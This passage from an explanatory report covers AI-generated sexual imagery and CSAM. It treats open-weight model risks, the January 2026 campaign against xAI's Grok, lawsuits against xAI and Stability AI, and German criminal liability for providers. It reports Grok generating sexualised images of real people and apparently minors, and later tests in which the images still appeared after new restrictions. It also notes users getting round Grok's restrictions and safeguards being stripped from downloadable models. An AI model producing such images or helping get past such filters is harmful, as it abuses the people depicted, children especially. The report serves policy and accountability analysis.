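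The researchers conclude that a few insufficiently safeguarded releases account for most of the harm, as they say happened with image models after 2022. Their counts show only that a few models dominate sexual video in general, and the researchers assume that abusive material follows the same pattern. Popularity explains some of the dominance, because the leading model family also produced 91% of the non-sexual videos on the same website. The difference between sexual and general use was larger on the forums, where the family's share of results was two and a half times as high on adult forums as on general ones. The study covered only English-language platforms.

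The developers of the dominant models published so little that it is also hard to tell which safeguards the models lacked. None of the technical reports for the ten families described training a model to suppress sexual content, or testing whether it stayed safe after someone modified it. The developer of the leading family wrote one sentence about filtering sexual content and gave no details. A company's statement that it filtered its data is therefore weak evidence that the filter worked. Five of the ten licences prohibited non-consensual sexual images, but a developer can hardly enforce a licence against someone who runs a private copy. Kamachee and colleagues wrote to all the developers and received one brief reply.

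Kamachee and colleagues argue that careful releases can still help when unsafe models are already available, and they compare the problem to online piracy. Determined people can still find pirated films, yet one study they cite found that removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%. Many people who make sexual deepfakes are teenagers with little technical skill, and extra effort may well put them off. The comparison works less well for offenders who adapt models to the likenesses of known victims, because they have already shown that they will make the effort.

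Another difficulty is that old models can remain useful for years. Researchers reported in December 2023 that the web dataset behind many image models contained CSAM. Its maintainers issued a cleaned version in August 2024, but people still commonly use models trained on the original. Banning a model from a website may only move it elsewhere. After a large model-sharing website banned models built to imitate real people in May 2025, users saved more than 5,000 of them and uploaded them to another host, where some stayed available for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests.

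Nobody can recall released weights, so a safer release today does not undo an unsafe one from 2022. But if the first capable model of a new kind has strong safeguards, offenders have no easier alternative until another developer releases a model with weaker ones. A company's precautions therefore matter most when its model can do something that no downloadable model can yet do.

Developers can release models carefully without keeping every model closed. Kamachee and colleagues point out that open-weight models support safety research and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. They recommend staged release, in which a developer first runs the model on its own computers, watches how people misuse it and fixes what it can before deciding whether to publish the weights. This is harder for small developers and academics, who may not be able to afford to run a service. Researchers are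 also working on models that resist harmful modification, but Kale and colleagues note that many of the methods require training on the material the developer wants to block, which the law rarely allows with CSAM.

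## Public pressure on xAI: the campaign over Grok's sexualised images

A provider can change a hosted model overnight, so campaigners can gain more by pressing that provider than by pressing the developer of a downloadable model, especially if the provider is well known. Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is a hosted model that people use through its own app and website and through Musk's social network X, which belongs to the same group of companies.

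### From the first complaint to the flood

In August 2025 xAI added a "spicy" mode for adult content to Grok's image and video generator. On 15 August fifteen groups led by the Consumer Federation of America asked regulators to investigate. According to *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok* (Winters, 2026), the generator was then part of a separate app that made it somewhat harder to use photographs of real people. Winters, who directs the federation's work on AI and privacy, was still asking for an investigation on 5 January 2026.

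By then the problem had moved to X and grown much larger. In late December, users began asking Grok's account on X to undress or sexualise people in photographs that others had posted, and the account published the results publicly.

Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) pointed out that a user had asked Grok to apologise for generating a sexualised image of two girls on 28 December, and that xAI itself had said nothing. Many people took Grok's apology as a confession by xAI, but it is poor evidence of what the company knew.

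### What AI Forensics counted

The first large count came from AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates technology platforms. *Grok Unleashed* (Bouchaud, 2026) describes two samples from 25 December to 1 January, neither filtered by content. One contained 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok's account, and the other 20,000 images that Grok had generated for about 8,500 users.

Bouchaud's original analysis found that at least a quarter of the 50,000 posts were requests for images. Later accounts confuse the posts with the requests, and even AI Forensics' own follow-up, *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), describes all 50,000 as requests for images. Almost all the posts were replies, usually to someone else's post.

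Bouchaud used a Google model to classify the images and checked 100 of them by hand. The model detected people in underwear, bikinis or similarly minimal clothing in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Only 6% of all the images showed public figures, so most of the people depicted were probably ordinary users or minor influencers.

The model classified 2% of the images, or about 400, as showing someone aged 18 or younger. Many of those people were fully clothed and the group included 18-year-olds, so this figure is not a count of CSAM. Bouchaud reviewed the images by hand and found 30 that showed girls or young women in minimal clothing, mostly bikinis or transparent clothes. Bouchaud made no legal assessment of them and did not claim that the sample represented all of Grok's output.

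Later estimates covered far more images. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images between 29 December and 9 January, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026). Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, reported at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women.

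Children appeared in about 0.8% of the sexualised images in the Center's estimate and 0.3% of the images with minimal clothing in Bouchaud's sample. The definitions differ, so the figures are not directly comparable. With millions of images, even a share below 1% amounts to thousands of pictures.

On 14 January Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made with Grok. His denial did not answer the complaint, since most of the images of young people that Bouchaud described showed some clothing. In some countries, sexualised images of children can be CSAM without full nudity.

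### January 2026 in order

The campaign, the government response and xAI's changes to Grok overlapped. The dates below come mainly from AI Forensics' timeline. *Elon Musk's Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images* (Chan, 2026) adds the early government demands, and *British watchdog opens Grok AI illegal-content probe* (Law Society of Ireland, 2026) gives the deadline that Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, set for X.

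| Date | Changes to Grok | Public pressure | State action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 January | | | France investigates; India gives X 72 hours to remove unlawful content; Malaysia investigates |
| 5–6 January | | The Consumer Federation of America renews its complaint; AI Forensics publishes its count | Ofcom demands an explanation by 9 January; the European Commission calls the images illegal |
| 8 January | | Women's Aid in Ireland leaves X | The Commission orders X to keep its documents about Grok |
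| 9 January | X limits image generation and editing to paying users | Three US senators write to Apple and Google | Ofcom's deadline falls |
| 12 January | | | Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok temporarily; Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 13–14 January | The share of Grok's images on X showing minimal clothing falls below 10% | The American Federation of Teachers announces it is leaving X; 28 groups write to Apple and Google | California opens an investigation |
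| 14–15 January | X announces a block on editing real people into revealing clothes, and further blocks in some countries | | |
| 16–17 January | X tells the Irish government it has stopped Grok from undressing people | Protesters gather at X's Dublin office | An Irish minister meets X |
| 26 January | | | The Commission opens a formal investigation |
| 2–4 February | | Australian campaigners report more than 1,000 emails to app-store executives | |

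The main campaign was "Get Grok Gone", run by the American women's rights group UltraViolet. It started a petition after X limited image generation to paying users, and on 14 January it published the letter from the 28 groups. The groups wanted Google to remove both X and Grok, because people could reach the image generator through either app (UltraViolet, *Coalition of 28 Digital Rights, Child Safety, and Women’s Rights Organizations*, 2026). They cited the Play Store's rules, including bans on apps that sexualise minors or generate content that facilitates child abuse. They sent Apple a similar demand. The signatories included the National Organization for Women, the parents' group ParentsTogether Action and #TeslaTakedown, a protest movement already opposed to Musk.

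Senators Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján had made the same demand five days earlier. *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, published by Senator Wyden's office, gives the companies a commercial reason to act. Both argue, including in court, that their stores are safer than downloading apps directly, and the senators said that ignoring Grok would undermine this claim. They added that the companies had not acted on Grok, yet had quickly removed lawful apps for reporting immigration enforcement when the US government pressed them to.

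Organisations that left X had other grievances too. Randi Weingarten, president of the 1.8-million-member American Federation of Teachers, called Grok's image generator "the last straw", Fox News reported. Women's Aid, an Irish domestic violence charity, said it had watched hatred and misogyny grow on X before the scandal became its "tipping point", according to Hot Press's *Women’s Aid exit X following Grok AI deepfakes controversy*.

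About 20 people protested outside X's Dublin office, Spearman reported in *Protest outside X offices in Dublin over AI deepfakes*. In Australia, the campaign group Collective Shout gave supporters a ready-made way to email the executives responsible for the app stores. More than 1,000 people had used it by early February, according to Cyber Daily's *Aussie activists call on app stores to remove Grok chatbot* (2026).

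### How much the protests achieved

Some of the best-known protests came too late to have caused the changes to Grok. X had already limited image generation to paying users when the senators sent their letter. Wyden criticised that change in a statement quoted in The Record's *Lawmakers call on app stores to remove Grok, X*. The Dublin protest came a day after X told the Irish government it had disabled the feature.

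The letter from the 28 groups also came late. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal clothing had already fallen from about half to below 10% by 13–14 January. X announced its broader block on 14 or 15 January (sources differ on the date). It had seen the letter for a day at most, so it could hardly have built the block in response, although the letter may have made the block harder to reverse.

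It is harder to tell how much each of the earlier pressures mattered. X made its first change on 9 January, the day of Ofcom's deadline. By then xAI had also faced a week of press coverage, AI Forensics' count, the renewed complaint and demands from several governments. All of these may have contributed.

The wording of xAI's promise suggests that governments mattered a great deal. CBS News' *Apple, Google face pressure to remove X and Grok* quotes the company as promising extra blocks on images of real people in bikinis or underwear "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". Public disgust alone would not explain a restriction that depends on each country's law. The Dublin Rape Crisis Centre (2026) objected that users in other countries could apparently still alter people's photographs.

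The European Union's Digital Services Act may also explain why the early changes concentrated on X rather than on Grok's standalone app, which was more explicit. AI Forensics noted in January that the act covered X but not Grok's own website and app. When X first restricted image generation to paying users, the standalone app still generated images for free, Bloomberg reported in *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026).

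Publicity was partly responsible for the government action. Complaints from French lawmakers led prosecutors in Paris to widen an existing investigation of X. Richard Boyd Barrett, an Irish opposition politician whose party led the Dublin protest, said public outrage had forced the government to start talking about legislation and enforcement, according to The Irish Times' *Protesters at X headquarters in Dublin call for criminal accountability* (2026). He had an interest in saying so, but the government had already begun meeting X. Protest and state pressure were therefore not independent causes, and it would be wrong to ask which was larger.

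The August complaint named xAI and much the same danger, but xAI went on to make the tool easier to use on real people. By January the images were public and governments were threatening action. Because these two changes came together, the comparison with August cannot show which mattered more, but it suggests that a complaint alone was not enough.

Campaigners also disagreed with xAI about whether the paid-only rule was a real concession. Paying users had made 22% of the images before the change and made almost all of them afterwards. If those users had kept making images at the same rate and nobody else had subscribed, the total would have fallen by 78%. But paying users could still make the same pictures, and Wyden and UltraViolet accused X of charging for abuse.

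### What Apple and Google did

Neither company removed the apps or answered the campaigners publicly in January. But in April NBC News obtained a letter that Apple had sent to the three senators on 30 January, which showed that Apple had acted privately.

Apple told the senators that it had found both X and Grok in breach of its rules and had required the developers to plan better moderation. Apple rejected xAI's first update as inadequate, according to The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*. Apple then found that X had largely fixed its problems but Grok had not, so it rejected another Grok update and warned that it might remove the app. It approved a later version after further changes.

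Apple's reported threat to remove Grok from the App Store is the clearest evidence that pressure from outside government changed Grok. Apple could block updates to the standalone app, which X's first restrictions did not cover. Apple stepped in after receiving complaints and seeing news coverage, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store*. But the published extracts do not identify who complained or when Apple first contacted xAI, so they do not show that the 28 groups' letter prompted Apple to act. Apple was also defending its conduct to senators who had accused it of doing nothing.

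Google may have acted privately, as Apple did, but there is no public evidence that it did. By April it had not published a reply to the senators, according to iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff*.

### What later tests of Grok found

Grok continued to make some sexualised images of real people after X announced new restrictions. Nine Reuters reporters tested the chatbot with photographs of themselves and told it that the people shown had not consented. Grok produced sexualised images in 45 of 55 attempts in the first round, according to Android Headlines' account of the results, *Grok AI produces sexualized images in recent tests despite new restrictions*. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* reported from the same tests that Grok's public account had stopped producing images on the same scale as before.

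In April, NBC News documented dozens of new cases from the previous month, though far fewer images than in January. The users it found had got round Grok's restrictions, whereas simple requests had been enough in December.

WIRED reported in June that Grok's website still hosted dozens of sexualised deepfakes of famous women, including a member of Congress. InternetUA's *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI* (2026) says some of them disappeared after WIRED asked about them. Canada's privacy commissioner had issued preliminary findings that xAI may have broken federal privacy law by failing to build in adequate safeguards from the start. The commissioner had not yet seen evidence that the new restrictions worked.

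NPR tried one simple request on several chatbots in July. Google's and OpenAI's chatbots refused, while the free version of Grok showed an image-loading error, WHYY reported. An error is weaker evidence of a safeguard than a refusal, and a single request does not test how a service responds to someone who keeps trying.

Reuters, NBC and WIRED reported on images of adults, so their results cannot show how well Grok now blocks CSAM. The law prevents journalists from running equivalent tests for images of children. AI Forensics found images and videos made with Grok that appeared to show minors as late as 19 January, and passed them to French regulators and a French reporting hotline.

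In November 2026 xAI said it had promptly tightened its protections and that it acts against users who try to break them, including by notifying the police. It called sexual content involving minors "abhorrent", whether real or AI-generated.

### How protest works and where it fails

Protest can push a company to change course by damaging its reputation, driving away customers, worrying its business partners or weakening its political standing. Grok's case suggests that some of these pressures matter much more than others.

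xAI seems to have worried less about damage to its reputation than many companies would. Musk sells Grok as an edgier alternative to its rivals, and xAI answered reporters' questions with the automated message "Legacy Media Lies". X lost well-known users when organisations left, but there is no evidence that it lost much money. A boycott by charities and unions is also less of a threat to a company with a customer like the US military, which, as UltraViolet noted, had announced an agreement to use Grok only weeks earlier.

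Partners and governments had more power, because Apple could keep Grok off iPhones and governments could block the service or take the company to court. SpaceX, which merged with xAI in 2026, told prospective investors in May that it had set aside $530 million for legal claims, including some about Grok. The published accounts do not include a separate amount for Grok, but the company had to put a figure on its legal risk just as it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

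An anonymous nudification site abroad is much harder to press in these ways. It has no public reputation to protect, and its customers come for the very thing campaigners object to. Protesters don't know whether it has an office or where that office would be. Naming the site may bring it new users, and its operators may be beyond the reach of the governments that campaigners can influence. The site depends on other businesses, such as web hosts and payment processors, but it can replace some of them under a new name.

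A model on a private computer is even harder to reach, because its user needs no app store or payment account, and pressure on the developer cannot change that copy. Public pressure can also favour weaker safeguards, as it did when users protested against Stability AI's filter in 2022.

Campaigners still had good reason to concentrate on xAI. In one 24-hour period, the researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or nudified images an hour from Grok's account on X. The five other leading sites together averaged 79 an hour. Mainstream services also bring nudification to people who would never look for a specialist site, so stopping the mass production of these images on X probably spared many victims, although determined offenders may have gone elsewhere in numbers that Oh's figures do not show.

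Focusing on one company can also let others escape attention. The Irish media research centre FuJo argued in *Accountability in the Face of Generative AI–Driven Sexual Abuse* that Google's and OpenAI's image tools also appeared to allow sexualised alterations of real people, and called for investigations of all three companies. NPR's July test suggests that Google and OpenAI have since blocked at least the simplest requests, though the test does not show why.

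### The campaigners' reply

Campaigners can answer that they do not need to pressure anonymous sites and private users directly. They can persuade lawmakers to change the rules and businesses that these services rely on to withdraw. For example, survivors helped to win Minnesota's nudification law, and campaigners have pressed payment companies to stop serving nudification sites.

The Grok episode offers some support for this. Włodzimierz Czarzasty, the speaker of Poland's parliament, used it in January to argue for a digital safety law that would make harmful content easier to remove. The campaign also widened from Grok to the app stores, which distribute dozens of lesser-known nudification apps. In April Senator Jon Ossoff wrote to Apple about nudification apps in general, citing news coverage of the campaign against Grok (*Letter to Apple re Nudify Apps*, 2026). The following month 55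 groups led by UltraViolet's sister organisation asked state attorneys general to take legal action against Apple and Google for offering such apps, according to the privacy group EPIC (2026).

Publicity also gave prosecutors material for lawsuits. On 23 November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued xAI and related companies under state consumer protection laws. Both states draw heavily on journalists' investigations, according to *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images made with AI* (Rankin, 2026). New Mexico sued Musk and the companies on 1 December (Willis, 2026, *New Mexico sues Elon Musk, xAI over Grok images of children*). As of early December, the claims in all three cases remained allegations.

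Virginia alleges that xAI removed standard safeguards to attract users, and that limiting image generation to subscribers simply made it profitable. The state also alleges that X misled the public in January about its new restrictions, because people could still make the images through Grok's own app and website. It is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation. If the court accepts the claim about misleading statements, companies could face penalties for breaking promises they make under public pressure.

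That would help with companies that make public promises and have assets a court can reach. Campaigners would still depend on hosts, payment processors and app stores to act against an anonymous site. If someone runs a model at home, there is no business to persuade, and a campaign can at most win a criminal law and the police resources to enforce it.

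## Apps built on another company's model: the lawsuit against xAI and Stability AI

The campaign over Grok concerned images that people made on xAI's own services, but many people use a model through another company's app. In March 2026, three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI over sexual images that they say came from such an app. The perpetrator had used neither Grok's own app nor X, according to Huo's *Tennessee teens sue Elon Musk's xAI over AI-generated child sexual abuse material* (2026).

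In July the plaintiffs told the court that the app relied on a model from Stability AI. The model's source affects what each company could have done to stop the perpetrator and what the plaintiffs can prove.

### The complaint of March 2026

The plaintiffs' account comes from the *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which their law firm, Lieff Cabraser, filed in a federal court in California on 16 March. In December 2025 an anonymous Instagram user told one plaintiff, known in court as Jane Doe 1, that someone she knew was sharing sexual images of her. She recognised the photographs used to make them, including one from a school dance and one from her yearbook. A link led her to similar material showing at least 18 other girls, many from her school.

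Police arrested the perpetrator later that month and searched his phone. They found that he had traded the images in group chats for sexual material of other children. In February police told the other two plaintiffs that he had altered pictures of them too.

The police told Jane Doe 2's mother that the perpetrator had used xAI's technology through an app on his phone. The lawyers concluded that the app used Grok under a licence from xAI or through access bought in some other way. They say that xAI keeps the model on its own servers, so those servers must have received the girls' photographs, made the abuse images and sent them back to the app. They accuse xAI of selling access to app makers, often abroad, in an attempt to "outsource the liability" for what Grok produces.

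Much of the licensing claim rests on "information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things they have reason to think are true but cannot yet show. The complaint does not name the app. It cites an announcement in which xAI offered its image generator to other companies and listed five customers. The announcement shows that xAI sells this kind of access, but it is dated 28 January 2026, about a month after the arrest, and does not show that this app had bought access in 2025.

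### One app, two possible models

The plaintiffs filed an amended complaint on 7 July, according to MLex's *Teens file amended US claims alleging Grok made sexual images of them* (2026). The new complaint added two plaintiffs, from Wyoming and Wisconsin, who say that men used Grok itself to make abuse images from childhood photographs of them.

It also added Stability AI as a defendant to the Tennessee teenagers' claims. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material expands* (2026) quotes the new allegation that the app on the perpetrator's phone "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools". In March the lawyers had said almost the same thing about Grok.

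Both statements could be true, because an app can offer several models or switch from one to another. The first identification may also have been wrong or incomplete. MLex's summary of the amended complaint still links the perpetrator's images to Grok. The plaintiffs took nearly four months to name the second company, although police had searched the phone before the lawsuit began.

Tracing the model behind an app is hard because users normally see only the app's brand, and the operator can change the model without telling them. The images may not identify the model either, and the teenagers' images had no label. Huo noted in March that Google and OpenAI digitally watermark their images as AI-generated, but that xAI had not adopted such a standard.

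Business records would be better evidence. If the app used Grok, xAI should have records of the app's account and perhaps of the requests, and a court could order xAI to produce them. If the app ran its own copy of a Stability AI model, Stability AI would have no such records, so the proof would have to come from the phone or the app's operator. Getting evidence from the operator could be difficult if the operator is abroad or has closed the app.

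Which model made the images affects the case against each company. If Grok made them, xAI had a chance to block each one. If the app ran a copy of a Stability AI model, Stability AI never handled the photographs or the results, and the case against it depends on how it trained and released the model. According to Lieff Cabraser, the plaintiffs now propose separate nationwide classes, one for people whose childhood images were altered with Grok and another for people whose childhood images were altered by apps built on Stability AI's models.

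According to CyberScoop's *Deepfake CSAM lawsuit against xAI, Grok expands*, the plaintiffs allege that Stability AI trained its first model on data containing CSAM and later dropped the stronger filtering of version 2.0 because users disliked it. They say these decisions led to the many nudification apps built on its models.

### About 7,000 images and one report

Jane Doe 4, the Wyoming plaintiff, alleges that her stepfather used xAI's Grok directly, rather than through another company's app, to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos of her. She alleges that he made them all from a single photograph taken when she was about 11 and traded them with other offenders.

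According to the amended complaint, xAI sent NCMEC only one report about her, in February 2026, after the stepfather made an especially violent request. The report included the original photograph but none of the generated images, and it left out his IP address, which investigators could have used to trace his internet connection. The plaintiffs say police asked xAI for the missing information several times and received no answer, and Lieff Cabraser says this delayed the investigation for weeks.

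The stepfather died two days after police searched his devices and charged him, so he will not stand trial. xAI's records could still confirm or disprove much of the account. The company did not respond to requests for comment from NPR or CyberScoop.

If the account is accurate, xAI failed even though the requests, the photograph and the results all passed through its own service, the situation in which a provider has the most information. It is unclear from the single report whether xAI's systems missed the other requests, or detected them but nobody reported them.

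Lieff Cabraser also says that, by early 2026, NCMEC had found 90% of xAI's reports unusable by police because they lacked information about the user. NCMEC itself has published only that more than half were unusable in 2025, and it saw improvement in early 2026.

An incomplete report may still be legal. Michigan Public cites a March report in which NCMEC explained that many companies omit useful information because the law does not require it. Even if the plaintiffs show that xAI's report was nearly useless, that may not prove xAI broke the reporting law.

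### What the plaintiffs must prove

The March complaint made 13 claims. Three use Masha's Law, which lets victims of certain federal child exploitation crimes sue for damages. The table lists the main things the plaintiffs must prove for each claim, besides showing that the company's conduct harmed them.

| Claim | What the plaintiffs must prove about the company |
|---|---|
| Producing CSAM (Masha's Law) | It knowingly made a sexual image from a picture of an identifiable child, intending to distribute it |
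| Distributing CSAM (Masha's Law) | It knowingly sent such an image to someone |
| Possessing CSAM (Masha's Law) | It knowingly held such an image |
| Benefiting from sex trafficking | It knowingly benefited from taking part in a venture that it knew, or should have known, was trafficking children for sex |
| Right of publicity (California) | It knowingly used the children's likenesses to advertise or sell its service without a parent's consent |
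| Unfair competition (California) | It engaged in an unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practice |
| Defective design, strict liability | Its product was unsafe in a foreseeable use, even if the company took care |
| Defective design, negligence | A reasonably careful company would have designed a safer product |
| Negligent undertaking | It took on the job of preventing CSAM, did it carelessly and so increased the risk |
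| Negligence per se | It broke a law meant to protect children like the plaintiffs from this kind of harm, here the duty to report CSAM |
| Negligent infliction of emotional distress | It carelessly caused severe distress to people it could have foreseen harming |
| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | It behaved outrageously, and either intended to cause severe distress or ignored a high chance of doing so |
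| Public nuisance | It unreasonably interfered with a right the whole public shares, and injured the plaintiffs in particular |

Masha's Law carries the most predictable penalty, because victims who win can choose a fixed $150,000 instead of their actual losses. In the complaint, the lawyers describe this amount as per victim but ask for it per violation. Even if the court allows it only once per person, every thousand class members could add $150 million in damages. The lawyers estimate that the class includes at least thousands of people.

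The hardest part of the Masha's Law claims to prove is that xAI acted "knowingly", because the model generates images automatically and the plaintiffs would have to show that someone at the company knew about a particular image. They have a reasonable argument that xAI produced the images, since the uploaded photographs were lawful and became abuse images only when the model altered them. The user chose what to ask for, but the model carried out every step.

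The lawyers cite Musk's promotion of Grok's sexual features and public complaints about altered photographs of children as evidence of what xAI knew. Many of those complaints date from around New Year 2026, after police had arrested the Tennessee perpetrator, so they cannot show what xAI knew when he made the images. The complaint that consumer groups sent to regulators in August 2025 would be better evidence because it warned of much the same danger months earlier, though it did not identify these images either.

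The lawyers also argue that xAI must have known the risk, because any generator that can make sexual images of adults can make them of children. Kale and colleagues' experiment with glasses supports treating such a model as dangerous. The lawyers go further and call it impossible to stop the model from making CSAM, but they overlook classifiers that can block a finished image before the user sees it. They also allege that xAI used none of the industry's standard safeguards. They acknowledge that Grok was instructed not to create CSAM, but argue that this instruction was bound to fail.

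The negligence and design claims are easier to prove on the question of knowledge, because the plaintiffs need to show only that xAI could have foreseen the harm, not that it knew about each image. The trafficking claim is harder to establish, because it depends on the court accepting that making and trading these images amounts to a commercial sex act.

Several of these claims apply differently to Stability AI. If the app ran its own copy of the model, Stability AI probably did not possess or distribute the finished images. The design claims fit better, but the lawyers may find it harder to say that nobody substantially changed the model between its release and its use, as they said of Grok in March. An app's developer may have altered a downloadable model and removed its safeguards. Stability AI could then argue that the developer and the user caused the harm. The plaintiffs answer that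 the actions of both were foreseeable when the company chose to publish the model.

### The companies' defences and Section 230

xAI had not filed an answer or asked the court to dismiss the case by April 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Doe v X.AI Corp*. Its conduct in another case suggests that it will blame users. In July xAI sued a man whom it accuses of making CSAM with Grok, claiming that he had created legal risk for the company and damaged its reputation. It said that it enforces its rules by suspending and closing accounts and reporting suspected abuse, according to PetaPixel's *xAI Sues Man for Using Grok to Create CSAM Deepfakes* (2026).

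Stability AI told NPR that it is "categorically wrong" to suggest safety is not a top priority. The company said it has robust safeguards and works with civil society groups and other companies to strengthen them. It did not say which safeguards still work once someone has downloaded a model.

Both companies could use Section 230 as a defence. This US law shields online services from liability for content that other people provide. The Tennessee case could test its limits, Miller wrote in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (2026). Social networks commonly claim this protection for photographs that users post, but a generative AI company's model makes a new image from the user's photograph and request.

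The plaintiffs would say that xAI created the illegal content and so cannot treat it as somebody else's. xAI could reply that Grok is a tool and that the person who gave the instruction is the author. If an intermediary app is involved, its operator could also claim to be only a conduit. Section 230 seems to fit Stability AI's defence less well, because the plaintiffs object to a product it released, not to content on a service it runs.

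The federal appeals court that covers California has not settled how far Section 230 protects companies from claims about product design. In August 2026 it let about 2,400 social media addiction lawsuits continue without deciding whether Section 230 blocked them, according to Stanciuc's *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (2026). Section 230 does not prevent federal criminal prosecutions.

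xAI has relied on procedure in a separate class action, which began in January over sexualised images of adults and later added a woman whose father allegedly altered pictures of her as a child. Watwe's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* lists many of the same kinds of claim, including defective design, negligence and public nuisance. xAI asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to move the case to Texas and to pause it during related criminal proceedings. The judge had allowed the plaintiffs to use pseudonyms and refused xAI's request to reverse that decision, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*.

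The request to move the case relies on X's terms of service, which require users to sue in northern Texas. xAI says that three of the plaintiffs accepted those terms by clicking a button and continuing to use X. The plaintiffs' lawyers dispute this. The argument is weaker against the fourth plaintiff, who apparently never used X. Victims of an outside app may never have agreed to any terms with the company whose model altered their photographs.

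Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* describes another proposed class action, whose plaintiff alleges that xAI trains Grok further on Grok's own abusive outputs. If that is true, xAI would find it harder to argue that only its users are responsible for these images.

### The controls a provider has over an app

The Tennessee plaintiffs argue that providers have a commercial reason to keep licensed models on their own servers, because a company that received a copy could leak or resell it. Hosting the model also lets the provider control how apps use it. But having an app between the provider and the user weakens each of these controls, some more than others.

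Before giving an app access, a provider can check the identity of the company behind it, ask what the app is for and look at how it is advertised. It can then reject apps marketed as able to undress people. These checks work less well when an app gets access through an intermediary. At least one customer in xAI's January announcement hosts generative models itself, and an app that buys access from such a business may never deal with the original provider. A banned operator can also return under a different company name.

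Contract terms can forbid sexual images of real people, require the app to keep records of its users and allow the provider to inspect those records. They also give the provider clear grounds for ending access, but they do not prevent the app from generating an image. To recover money for a breach, the provider has to find the operator and sue it somewhere a court can enforce the judgment, and a small company abroad may close instead.

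Filtering on the provider's own servers is the strongest control because it does not depend on the honesty of the app's developer. If Grok did make the Tennessee images, xAI could have checked the photographs, the requests and the results much as it could on its own app, but it would have lacked context about the user. A provider can partly make up for this by applying stricter rules to apps than to its own users, for example by refusing to edit any photograph of a real person into a sexual image.

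Monitoring suffers more from the loss of context. Seven thousand sexual images made from one photograph should stand out on a single person's account. If that person instead used an app that produced a million images a month under one shared account, they would be 0.7% of the monthly total. A code for each user, like the one OpenAI encourages, would help, but a dishonest operator could assign misleading codes.

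As a last resort, the provider can end the app's access, which gives an operator that earns money from the licence a reason to cooperate. But the app can move to another provider or to a downloadable model. As the July amendment shows, a user might not notice the change.

None of these controls applies to open weights, because the developer doesn't vet the people who download the model or handle their requests. The plaintiffs' case against Stability AI therefore focuses on decisions the company made before release.

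### When a provider could be criminally liable

The lawsuit can make companies pay damages, but it cannot send anyone to prison. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues) examines when the people behind a model could be guilty of a crime under German law. The analysis, from January 2026, starts with a case in which someone in Germany downloads a general-purpose model and uses it to make realistic CSAM. Two prosecutors and two legal scholars assessed this case and several variations, then resolved their disagreements.

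German criminal law applies only to individuals, so the risk falls on a company's legal representative rather than the company, or on an independent developer or researcher. The user who makes the image is the main offender. The person responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding and abetting, but only if they acted intentionally, whereas carelessness could be enough for several claims in the American lawsuit.

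A person can have intent if they recognised the risk of CSAM and consciously accepted it, even if they didn't want the crime to happen. Good safeguards are therefore an important defence. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues think aiding and abetting is unlikely if the provider uses state-of-the-art moderation and reduces the risk to a tolerable level. Missing or outdated safeguards may show that the provider accepted the risk, and a provider with technical expertise will find it harder to claim ignorance.

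Banning CSAM in the terms of use does not protect a provider from prosecution, and the ban may even be evidence that the provider foresaw the problem. Hosting the model abroad does not guarantee protection either, because German prosecutors can pursue CSAM offences committed abroad by foreigners. Saying that the model is meant to produce nudity can support a finding of intent, and intent is clear if the stated purpose is to produce CSAM.

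A hosted service's safeguards must be up to date at each request, while a downloadable model's safeguards must be up to date when the user downloads it, even if the developer published it years earlier. The download rule is awkward for a model in a permanent archive, because its developer may be unable to change or remove it.

When another company modifies a model, liability shifts mainly to whoever modified it last, because the original developer is further removed from the user's crime. If an app builder altered a Stability AI model, a German prosecutor would probably look first at the app builder, though Stability AI could still be liable. But the provider of a licensed model still handles each request, so if it used weak filters on traffic from apps, it would struggle to blame the app alone.

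What a provider knows also matters after a model has made an image. A provider that unknowingly stores a user's CSAM is not automatically liable, but once it learns of the material, it must remove or block it without delay. If it knowingly lets users share CSAM through its service, it may be guilty of aiding distribution. A person who knowingly sells user data containing CSAM could be a main offender.

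Mojica-Hanke and colleagues recommend that providers look for misuse, although these rules might seem to reward them for not looking. They prefer hosted models because a provider that can see misuse can also stop it, and a failure to moderate may itself be evidence of intent. A report to the authorities can also establish what a provider knew, so a company that had reported a user, as xAI allegedly reported Jane Doe 4's stepfather, could hardly claim ignorance if it kept serving him.

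It is uncertain whether prosecutors would bring such a case. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues knew of no criminal proceedings against a provider of generative AI when they wrote, although Paris prosecutors widened an existing investigation of X that same month because of Grok. German prosecutors have charged an executive over users' material before. In 1998 a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary, an internet provider, a two-year suspended sentence because customers had accessed CSAM through its service. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year, but no law settled German providers' legal position until 2007.

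Mojica-Hanke and colleagues suggest that legislators could avoid a similar delay by setting out what providers must do to prevent CSAM and what happens if they fail. Without such a law, a German prosecutor has to infer the duty from the general rules on aiding and abetting, and developers have to guess which safeguards would satisfy a court.

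## Making the tool itself illegal: the UK Crime and Policing Act 2026

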